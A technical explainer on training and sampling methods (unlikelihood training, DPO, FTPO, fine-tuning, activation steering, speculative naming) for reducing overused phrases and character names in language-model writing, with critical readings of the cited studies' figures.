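Training can make a model avoid overused phrases without a sampler that slows generation. This is harder than most fine-tuning because the model gives these phrases such high probabilities. In the earlier example, "Elara" has a logit of 5 after "Once upon a time, Princess" and "Nadia" has 3. Training has to shift the gap between them by 4 to put "Nadia" two points ahead. When a model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and "Mural" 0.05%, the gap is ln(0.99/0.0005), or about 7.6, so giving "Mural" the same lead would take a shift of 9.6. The same weights also produce the logits for all other text, so changes this large can easily damage the rest of the model's writing.

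### Unlikelihood training

Researchers were already training models away from particular words in 2019. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adds a penalty to ordinary next-token training. If *x* is the correct next token and *C* is a set of unwanted ones, the loss is

−log *p*(*x*) − α Σ log(1 − *p*(*c*)), summed over the tokens *c* in *C*.

The penalty is almost zero when an unwanted token is improbable and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1. The original aim was to stop models from repeating themselves, so the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the text.

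Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the penalty to words that a chatbot used more often than people did. They multiplied each word's penalty by

*p*_model · log(*p*_model / *p*_human),

which is the word's frequency in the model's text times the logarithm of its overuse ratio. This favors words that are both common and overused. In the earlier table of invented counts, "moonward" would get less than a thousandth of the weight of "Elara". The method cut the chatbot's overuse of common words by 9 percentage points, to the human rate, and people preferred talking to the retrained chatbot. The problem at the time was the reverse of today's, since models leaned too heavily on the most ordinary words and now they overuse rare ones such as "shimmered".

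Penalizing one word doesn't determine what replaces it. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes the token-level penalty for raising the probability of irrelevant words. With α = 1, whenever the unwanted token has a probability above 50%, training raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they fit the sentence. A model's overused phrases often have probabilities that high.

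### What DPO does to other responses

DPO specifies a preferred response as well as a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined its loss for a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ as

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

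The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, with β = 0.1, if the preferred response's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected response's from 50% to 0.5%, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52. The 54.5 percentage points that the two responses lost go to responses outside the training pair.

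*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how log-probabilities changed in a small model, Pythia-410M. Preferred responses fell by 11.9 and rejected responses by 26.4. Unrelated responses fell about as much as the rejected ones (by 25 to 28, depending on the measure). The main gain was 5.9, for the output the model already favored most.

Softmax explains much of this pattern, since most of the probability that a token loses goes to the leading alternative, as with Elara and Nadia. Lowering the probability of a rejected token that is already improbable helps little and can still distort the rest of the distribution.

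Mouiche and Bahi therefore weaken the push against a rejected response once it has become improbable. With this change, preferred responses rose by 1.2 to 1.3 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. They didn't test the method on slop phrases, and improvements to DPO have a mixed record. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 variants beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple tests.

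Preference training can even move probability to a response with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained a small OLMo model to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The cause is how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and the logit is the inner product of the two. Suppose the token vectors are (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, 1) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of their difference, (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the text's vector lowers the logit of "No" by 3 and that of "Never" by 4, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 3.

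This is a particular risk when suppressing slop, because a good replacement for a phrase often resembles it. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model represents it similarly to the rejected response. More seriously, when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop.

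### How FTPO works

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to make large changes to a few tokens while holding the rest of the vocabulary in place. Each training example has three parts:

- the prompt and the model's response up to the point where a banned phrase would begin, such as "Once upon a time, Princess";
- one rejected token, the first token of the banned phrase ("Elara");
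- several chosen tokens that would also fit there ("Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya", "Isolde").

The Antislop Sampler produces these examples as it backtracks. In the published settings, the program discards any example with fewer than four chosen tokens. It also removes some examples of the most common banned phrases so that they don't dominate the dataset.

The loss has three terms. The preference term raises each chosen token above the rejected one. If *y*[*c*] is the logit of a chosen token and *y*[*r*] that of the rejected token, the gap is Δ = *y*[*c*] − *y*[*r*]. A chosen token needs to lead by a margin *m*, which is 2 by default. Each one that falls short incurs a penalty of

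log(1 + exp(*m* − Δ)),

which is large when the token is far behind.

This penalty never quite reaches zero, so on its own it would keep widening the gap forever. FTPO multiplies it by a weight

*w* = (*m* − Δ)/*m*, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The weight is 1 while a chosen token is behind the rejected one, shrinks once it takes the lead, and reaches 0 at the margin. The preference term is the weighted average of the penalties. For a margin of 2 and three chosen tokens with gaps of −3, 1 and 2, it works out like this:

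| Gap Δ | *m* − Δ | Penalty | Weight | Penalty × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 5.007 | 1 | 5.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.313 | 0.5 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5.664 and the weights sum to 1.5, so the preference term is about 3.78. Almost all of it comes from the token that is still behind. The token with a gap of 2 contributes nothing, although its unweighted penalty would be 0.693.

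A lead of 2 makes a chosen token exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one. If each of the four alternatives leads "Elara" by exactly 2, "Elara" gets about 3% of the five names' combined probability.

DPO has no such stopping point. For single tokens, the quantity in its square brackets is the change in the gap between the two tokens' logits since training began. With β = 0.1, the gradient on those logits falls to a tenth of its initial size only after the gap has widened by about 29.

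The second term limits how far the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move from their original values. Each can move by up to 0.5 in either direction without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty is the square of the excess, so a logit that has moved by 3.5 incurs a penalty of 9. FTPO averages these penalties over the chosen and rejected tokens and multiplies the result by 0.05. This weight is small enough that the logit for "Elara" can still fall a long way if necessary.

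The third term covers every other token in the vocabulary. It is 0.4 times the average squared change in their logits, with no free range. Because it averages over so many tokens, it works better against a general drift than against a single stray word. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, one unlisted name whose logit rises by 3 adds only about 0.00002 to the loss.

Both penalties apply to logits because a token's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. In the earlier example, lowering Elara's logit from 5 to 2 raised Freya's probability from 4% to 21%, although Freya's logit stayed at 2. A penalty on probability changes would have resisted that harmless rise.

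FTPO trains only on the first token of a banned phrase. Like backtracking, it may therefore also make the model less likely to use harmless phrases that start with the same token.

### Results on three models

Paech and colleagues trained Google's gemma-3-12b with both FTPO and DPO on the same kind of final-token examples, using banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. They trained only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into logits, and the feed-forward parts of the last five layers, where they used a LoRA adapter with a high rank of 256. Training stopped once the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 85% of cases. They then tested FTPO on Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B with 1,000 patterns.

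In the table below, "removed" is the reduction in banned patterns on new writing prompts. GPT-5 graded writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded long stories of about 30,000 tokens. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set to 100. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests grade-school math.

| Model | Removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
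|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b, original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 | 0.864 |
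| Mistral-Small, original | – | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 0.812 | 0.900 |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 89.5% | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102 | 0.811 | 0.895 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | – | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 0.801 | 0.929 |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 66.4% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 100 | 0.799 | 0.923 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO at every list size and did much less damage. The difference is clearest in long stories, where training with DPO on 8,000 patterns cut the original score by almost half, compared with about a fifth on shorter pieces. Tests of only short outputs could therefore miss much of the harm.

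In the table, gemma's MMLU score fell from 0.590 to 0.559 and its long-story score from 51.3 to 47.5 after FTPO training with 2,000 patterns, although the abstract says FTPO maintains or improves performance on MMLU, GSM8K and creative writing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the researchers ran the full test, a drop of three percentage points is too large to be chance. Oddly, neither score fell with 8,000 patterns. DPO's MMLU score was also lowest with 2,000 patterns, the shortest list, so the cause may be something about that training set rather than FTPO itself.

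Llama was more fragile than the other two models and tended to repeat itself after preference training. Paech and colleagues therefore trained only its output layer, which is probably why FTPO removed just 66% of the banned patterns. The gemma results may not hold for every large model.

The comparison also depends on DPO's settings. The DPO runs in the table used β = 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1.0 reduced the drop in quality to less than 1%, but DPO then removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. DPO also trained on only one chosen token per example, while FTPO trained on several, so the experiment doesn't show how much of FTPO's advantage comes from its loss function and how much from the extra tokens.

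### What happens without the safeguards

Paech and colleagues also weakened or strengthened individual parts of FTPO, this time training gemma until the chosen tokens won in 95% of cases. The last three columns show how far the average logit moved:

| Version | Writing quality | Removed | Chosen | Rejected | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
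| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Penalty eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

A margin of 16 is so large that the weight almost never switches off. With that margin, the model stopped using nearly all of the banned phrases, but its writing collapsed into repetitions of a single word. Removing the penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens also ruined the writing. The paper's text reports a 71% loss in quality without the penalty, but the scores in its table work out to 42%. The 71% figure matches the version with the margin of 16.

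The gap between chosen and rejected tokens, which is DPO's measure, widened by 5.2 in the default version and 5.4 in the version without the penalty. The default preserved the quality of the model's writing, but the version without the penalty lost two-fifths of its quality score while the logits of all tokens drifted. A developer who tracks only how often the model prefers chosen tokens to rejected ones could easily miss this failure.

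The stronger penalty preserved the quality of the writing but kept the model from learning enough. By the end of training, the chosen tokens won in only 74% of cases, and nearly half of the banned phrases remained. The default value of 0.05 worked for Gemma, but another model may need a different one.

### Fine-tuning on plain examples

FTPO needs a fixed point where an unwanted phrase begins, so it is better suited to the name "Elara" than to the construction "It's not X, it's Y". Paech and colleagues suppressed that construction with the sampler, not with training. Boggia tried training against it in Italian, and the methods ranked in the opposite order from what DPO's reputation would suggest.

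Boggia pairs an emphatic text with a plain version of the same content. For example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes a sentence about working as a consultant who focuses on organizational change. A LoRA adapter trained with DPO on 570 pairs ranked its training pairs correctly. In new texts, however, the construction shown in the example became more common, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. A second adapter, trained by supervised fine-tuning on only the plain versions from 797 pairs, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

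A plausible reason is that DPO can meet its training objective by making the emphatic versions in the dataset less likely, without making plain writing likely enough for the model to produce it. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the plain text. However, Boggia didn't measure these probabilities, and the two attempts used different amounts of data. There was also no significance test, and the rise under DPO is small enough that it could be chance. The drop under supervised fine-tuning is far larger and less likely to be chance.

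A rate of 1.7 is well below the human rates of about 14 in Italian speeches and 12 in argumentative essays. Instead of training the adapter again, Boggia turned it down:

| Adapter strength | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argumentative essays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
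| 1 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

At a strength of 0.75, essays contain the construction at close to the human rate, but speeches no longer contain it. Boggia suggests about 0.4 for speeches, but at that setting essays would probably still contain it three times as often as human essays do. No single strength suits both genres, so a developer would have to adjust the strength for each type of text.

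The rate in promotional texts jumped to 96 at an adapter strength of 0.25. Boggia takes this as evidence that an adapter can worsen a habit at low strength before reducing it at higher strength. It could also be noise, because each genre's figure comes from just two prompts with six texts each. The experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and relied only on informal reading to check whether the texts kept their meaning.

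### Removing a style direction

A developer may be able to change a model's general style without a banlist or any training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that seems to carry much of its recognizable style. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. At each layer, they form a long vector for every token.

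The method, PASTA, needs the post-trained model and its base version. Both continue the same 25 passages, and the program averages each model's vectors at every layer. Subtracting the base model's average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction *v*. As the post-trained model writes, the program removes the part of each vector *h* that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*.

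With α = 1, this removes the component of *h* along *v* completely. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Each layer yields a different direction, so the researchers kept the one that most reduced the share of texts that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged as machine-written.

Pangram originally flagged at least 95% of the texts from each of eleven models. On new passages, PASTA lowered that share by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of them, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing random directions instead lowered it by less than two points in the four models tested. Detectors that weren't used to choose the direction also flagged fewer texts after PASTA. But PASTA had little effect on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B, where the share flagged by Pangram fell by six points or less.

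PASTA made the texts more direct, with less polish and formatting, and somewhat lowered their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them above the base model's texts but below the ordinary post-trained model's in both fluency and relevance. The five models compared included the two on which PASTA barely worked, so the loss of quality may be greater where it does work. Stronger settings lowered detection further but damaged the writing.

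Detection rates are a poor substitute for counting slop phrases, because a text can evade detection and still use a stock name such as Elara. The direction also reflects everything that differs between the two models, which may include safety training as well as style. PASTA is therefore promising for research on where a model represents style, but it is imprecise for removing particular phrases.

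### Restoring variety

Models overuse phrases partly because post-training makes their output less varied overall. Karouzos and colleagues found that this loss of variety lies in the model's weights, not in the step-by-step format that reasoning models use for their answers, so changing the format is unlikely to reverse it. Two studies from 2026 instead change the weights to restore variety in general.

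In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) reset some layers of a post-trained model to their pre-trained values. To choose the layers, they asked the model for random characters, such as an integer from 0 to 5, and picked the replacement that spread the probability most evenly without producing many invalid answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best choice was layers 12 to 17 of 32. The search required no training and took an hour or less per model on a single processor.

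Averaged over three models and three kinds of creative writing, variety rose by 42.5% and quality fell by 2.1%. Blending all the weights of the two versions raised variety by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Variety here means how much the meanings of 32 answers to one prompt differ. More varied stories might well use the name Elara less often, but Zhang and colleagues didn't count names or phrases.

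The other approach is to fine-tune on enough human writing. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a model that picks Elara 84% of the time, Nadia 11% and Freya 4%, that chance is about 0.73. If people chose the three names equally often, it would be 0.33, and the model would repeat itself about 2.2 times as often as people do.

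They also proved a limit on this difference. If *p* is the distribution of human answers and *q* the model's, then

|C(*p*) − C(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*),

where C is the chance of a match and KL is the measure of distance between distributions introduced earlier. A model that imitates human answers closely enough must therefore also match their variety.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes made the ratio worse. One model that began close to the human level rose to 2.2 before recovering.

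Fiction would probably take far more data than survey questions, because a story can continue in countless ways while a survey question has only a handful of possible answers. Skobelev and colleagues also found improvement on computer programs but didn't test stories. Their result is still a good reason to prefer human text for the plain examples in supervised fine-tuning, since a model trained on another model's text would learn the other model's frequencies instead of human ones.

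### Checks before release

The developer should first count the banned phrases in outputs for prompts that weren't in the training data, separately for each genre. The target is the rate in human writing, not zero. Boggia recommends also checking that the new texts keep their meaning and asking people whether the style suits the genre. The developer also needs to take a new fingerprint to catch any phrases the model now overuses in place of the banned ones.

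Overused phrases need to be counted separately in each language. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma with Antislop halved the concentration of stock story openings in English, but the most common Spanish opening remained.

The quality tests should include long texts, where DPO damaged quality most in the gemma experiments. Someone should read several of them in full, looking for repetition and misspellings. The retrained model also needs to take the same knowledge, math and safety tests as the original. Safety tests matter even for a change that seems purely stylistic, because the refusal rate fell sharply in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

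As with soft bans, a few test prompts should call for the banned words. If the model avoids the words even on those prompts, training has suppressed them too strongly.

During training, it helps to record the logits of chosen, rejected and unrelated tokens separately. If the logits of the chosen tokens fall or those of the unrelated tokens drift, the developer should stop and return to an earlier checkpoint, even if the training score is still improving. It also helps to keep the LoRA adapter as a separate file, in case users find a problem that the tests missed.

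## Checking whether new phrases replace the banned ones

A model that has stopped using banned phrases may have started overusing others. The suppression score that Paech and colleagues report doesn't measure this, because it counts only the banned patterns. A model that replaced every banned phrase with the same new one would still score 100%.

General measures of vocabulary can also miss displacement. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories under eight naming strategies and measured the share of word pairs that were distinct. The average stayed between 0.968 and 0.977 under all eight, even though the repetition of character names fell by as much as 95%. Names make up too little of a story to change this measure much.

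Finding the new phrases requires profiling the model again, which the Antislop pipeline does in a second round. It generates more stories with the first banlist in force, looks for overused patterns and can add the new ones to the list. According to a comment in its configuration file, two rounds are enough to catch most slop.

However, the settings that Paech and colleagues published for their list of 2,000 patterns allow no additions after the first round, so the second round couldn't have caught any new phrases. They also profiled a trained version of gemma-3-12b again for their family tree, but the tree doesn't show which phrases the model overused after training.

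The second round also comes before training, so it can't replace a check of the finished model.

### The Slop Ratio

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested displacement directly, using character names. They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt gave the model five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, to include in a fixed order. The 20 models the researchers count are versions of ten underlying models, such as Qwen 3.6 with and without reasoning. Most are small or inexpensive, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

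They measured repetition with the Slop Ratio (SR), which is the probability that two characters picked at random from a collection of stories have the same name. If name *i* belongs to *c*ᵢ characters and there are *N* named characters in total, then

SR = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

The measure needs no list of slop names, so a newly overused name counts as much as an old one. Each name's part of the sum goes into the known component if at least 2% of the characters in the model's normal stories had that name, and into the emergent component otherwise.

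Suppose a model's stories contain ten characters, five named Elara and five with unique names. The ratio is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 0.222, and all of it is known. The developer then bans "Elara", and the next ten characters include three named Hemlock and seven with unique names. The ratio is now (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 0.067, and all of it is emergent. The ban removed 70% of the repetition, but a developer who searched only for "Elara" would miss the remaining 30%.

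### Banning a model's 20 favorite names

Three of the eight strategies were normal writing, a general instruction to avoid clichéd names, and a ban on each model's 20 most frequent names. In a two-pass strategy, the model wrote the story with placeholders and named the characters afterward. In another, a reviewer checked names against a database and asked for changes when a name had appeared too often. The last three were versions of the researchers' method, speculative naming.

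This table gives averages for seven of the strategies. They leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which named only about 30 characters in its normal stories. Tokens are relative to normal writing:

| Strategy | Emergent part of SR | Share of top name | Share of top five names | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | 0.002 | 20.9% | 45.5% | 1 |
| General instruction | 0.005 | 22.8% | 47.7% | – |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.014 | 7.9% | 22.7% | 1.34 |
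| Two passes | 0.011 | 10.2% | 25.5% | 2.99 |
| Reviewer | 0.008 | 5.0% | 16.0% | 2.76 |
| Speculative naming, moderate | 0.004 | 3.4% | 12.0% | 3.28 |
| Speculative naming, strict | 0.004 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.30 |

The general instruction didn't help. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was small enough to be chance.

The ban reduced the known part of the ratio from 0.0703 to 0.0021 but raised the emergent part to 0.0142, the highest of any strategy. Before the ban, the most common character names in about 200 stories by Gemma 3 27B were Tiber (68 characters) and Elara (42). Under the ban, they were Hemlock (44) and Fitzwilliam (36). Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog.

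Llama had the worst result. It rarely names characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. Its Slop Ratio rose from 0.028 to 0.081.

The ban also made the names less realistic. Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked first names against official registers and found that the share of real names fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German. The German register covers only babies born in Berlin in 2023, so it probably lacks many ordinary names. Those gaps would make both German figures too low, but they can't easily explain a fall of four-fifths.

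### Did the ban only displace the repetition?

Static banlists reduced total repetition in tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, so their figures don't support their conclusion that these lists "merely displace" it. Excluding Llama, the known and emergent parts of the ratio add up to 0.0163 under the ban, compared with about 0.073 in normal writing, a fall of 78%. Including Llama, the only model whose ratio didn't go down, the fall is 72%. The emergent part grew by less than a fifth of what the known part lost.

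The emergent part also had to start near zero, because any name that was common in the normal stories counts as known by definition. A new favorite could therefore only raise it.

However, the Slop Ratio can overstate the improvement a reader would notice. Because it depends on squared counts, it falls sharply when several moderately common names replace one very common name. A name shared by 20% of characters contributes about 0.04. Four names with 5% each contribute only 0.01 in total, although a fifth of the characters still have an overused name. The ban halved the combined share of the top five names, which is less sensitive to this kind of replacement.

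Banning 20 names removed between half and three-quarters of the repetition, but it also led to stranger names. Someone who wants to see "Elara" less often and doesn't mind an occasional "Hemlock" could reasonably accept that.

The researchers say the same displacement occurs when training suppresses the names, but their evidence for this is weaker. A version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO had a Slop Ratio of 0.044 without any ban in the prompt, about half that of the original model. Tiber was still its most common name. It named 47 characters Tiber, compared with 68 for the original, and "Flora" entered the top three with 15. This looks more like incomplete suppression than displacement. When the researchers then banned that version's top 20 names in the prompt, Fitzwilliam appeared 51 times.

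### Penalizing names as they accumulate

A fixed list can't include names that become common only after the ban. Speculative naming deals with this by keeping a running count of names. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names. It then proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability, and a program picks one.

The program gives every name a score. The score is the name's share of all characters in the model's normal stories or its share in the current run, whichever is larger. A set's score *s*ᵢ is the sum of its names' scores. If the model gave the set a probability of *p*ᵢ, the program picks it with a probability proportional to

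*p*ᵢ · exp(−λ*s*ᵢ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model proposes "Elara and Leo" with a probability of 60% and "Nadia and Tomas" with 40%. Elara accounts for 18% of the characters so far, Leo for 7%, and the other two for none. With λ = 10, the chance of choosing Elara and Leo falls from 60% to about 11%.

The strict version rejects any set containing a name with a score of 2% or more, then picks the most probable set that remains. If it rejects all five, it picks the set with the lowest score.

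The strict version lowered the average Slop Ratio by 95%, to about 0.004. Most of this reduction came from drafting several sets. With λ at zero, the program ignores the running count and draws a set according to the model's probabilities, which alone lowered the ratio by 89%. Adding the penalty based on the running count removed about half of what was left. The penalty's effect is clearest for names that keep recurring. In a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 without the penalty, Elara remained the most common name throughout, at 9% to 12% of characters, but it soon lost that position when the penalty was applied.

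The method also kept names more realistic than the ban did. Under the strict version, 43.7% of English names and 41.9% of German names were in the registers. The share fell most in Spanish, from 65.0% to 53.8%.

The 95% figure depends on how the researchers counted. They treated "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. About 40% of the names produced by speculative naming were full names, compared with 3% to 5% in normal writing. Under the strict version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's three most common names were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. When the researchers counted only first names, the average ratio was 0.0100, barely better than the reviewer's 0.0108. Since few names in normal writing have a surname, the reduction by first name is probably closer to 86%.

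Part of the problem may be the tracker. The paper initially describes it as scoring first names, but its list of limitations describes it as scoring full names. Scoring full names would let a model reuse "Kaelen" by changing the surname.

The full names also introduced a new kind of repetition, which the Slop Ratio doesn't measure. The stories use a character's full name at nearly every mention, while human authors switch between the full name, the first name and a pronoun.

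Three people, one of them the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each story. They found the strict version's names more natural than those in normal writing in 6 of the 8 pairs where a majority had a preference. They judged normal writing more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result is statistically significant, and with so few pairs, only a very large difference would have been.

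Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as normal writing. Its running count takes effect only after 50 names, so new names can become overused early in a run. The researchers tested it only with pictograms in the prompt. In a separate test without pictograms, the stories became more alike regardless of the characters' names.

The method may not transfer easily to other slop phrases, which are harder to swap than names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common, but haven't tested this.

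### Tells across model versions

Druck tracked something similar across successive versions of commercial models. He calls a pattern a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as human writers do. His study first appeared in September 2026, and an update on October 1 added Claude Opus 5.5.

His employer, Graphite, is a marketing firm, and Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* repeats Gizmodo's advice to treat the results with caution for that reason. The basic method is still sound. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* explains that the models wrote articles from summaries of human articles published before ChatGPT. The two sets therefore match in topic and genre, and the human baseline should contain little or no machine-written text. Graphite has also released the articles and counts, so other researchers can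 check them.

Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per thousand words, according to Clubic, and Opus 5.5 uses 0.015, or about one every 67,000 words.

The total number of tells has changed much less. Clubic reports 3,746 for Claude Opus 4, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra has around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Druck told TechCrunch that the total stays about the same because new tells appear as companies remove the most obvious ones. The total did change little between the two latest models in each family, but it fell 29% from Opus 4 to Opus 5.

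The individual phrases have changed a lot. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does, while Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as people do. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some replacements closely resemble the old phrases. Punto Informatico reports that Opus 5.5 has moved from "it's not X, it's Y" to "it's more than an X, it's a Y", which a regular expression searching for "not" would miss.

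Counting tells is a crude measure because a phrase that models use 2.1 times as often as people counts as much as a much more overused one like "this matters". If a company reduced a hundred phrases from fifty times the human rate to three times, the total wouldn't change. Some of the turnover is also chance, since a phrase drops off the list if it moves from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate.

Graphite's other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has no such threshold. It measures how far a model's word frequencies are from those of human writers, and it is zero when they are identical. It fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, so Claude's choice of words is becoming more human. GPT's has recently moved slightly the other way, with the divergence rising from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra.

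None of this shows that suppression caused the new tells. Each version differs from the last in its training data and rewards, so "this matters" might have become common even if Anthropic had done nothing about em dashes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because they gave the same model the same task with and without the ban.

### Other evidence on the em dash

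The Economist ran a similar comparison in the summer of 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *How to spot AI writing*. Its journalists had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of the magazine's articles from summaries, and compared 1.2 million words of human and machine text. They also compared the machine text with American newspapers and popular novels. They found that software updates had changed which words models overuse, and that "delve" was no longer one of them.

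In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026) on the technology blog Daring Fireball, the magazine reports that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, and that ChatGPT used markedly fewer. This was before the release of Opus 5.5. The ChatGPT result supports Graphite's. The Claude result differs slightly, since Graphite found that Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, but the two studies used different human baselines and may have tested different versions of Claude.

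Earlier models were much harder to stop from using em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models from five companies and found rates from zero em dashes per thousand words for Meta's Llama models to 9.1 for GPT-4.1. Some of the models kept using them even when explicitly told not to. The study attributes this to Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists that is common in training data.

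The decline in em dashes in articles may not hold for every kind of text. Roongta and colleagues found that models still used many more em dashes than people did in emails, posts and workplace chat.

A model can also replace em dashes with another form of dash. The blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* reports that, in a programmer's search of his own coding sessions, Opus 5 wrote double hyphens where earlier models had used em dashes. This is one person's log, but it shows how counting a single character can mislead. Druck counts double hyphens as em dashes, so this substitution shouldn't explain the decline that Graphite found.

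### How to measure again

A developer who has suppressed a list of phrases can check for displacement as follows:

1. **Profile the original model twice**, using different random samples from the same prompts. The two lists will differ somewhat by chance, which shows how much change to expect when nothing has happened.
2. **Profile the suppressed model on the same prompts**, which must not have been part of its training. The form of the prompt matters as well. When Qwen 3.5 saw the pictograms as an image instead of a list of words, its Slop Ratio was 0.014 instead of 0.135, a bigger difference than most bans achieve.
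3. **Rank every word, phrase and sentence pattern again** by overuse ratio, with no reference to the old banlist. Then list the ones that have grown most since the first profile. A phrase that is both overused and growing is a likely replacement.
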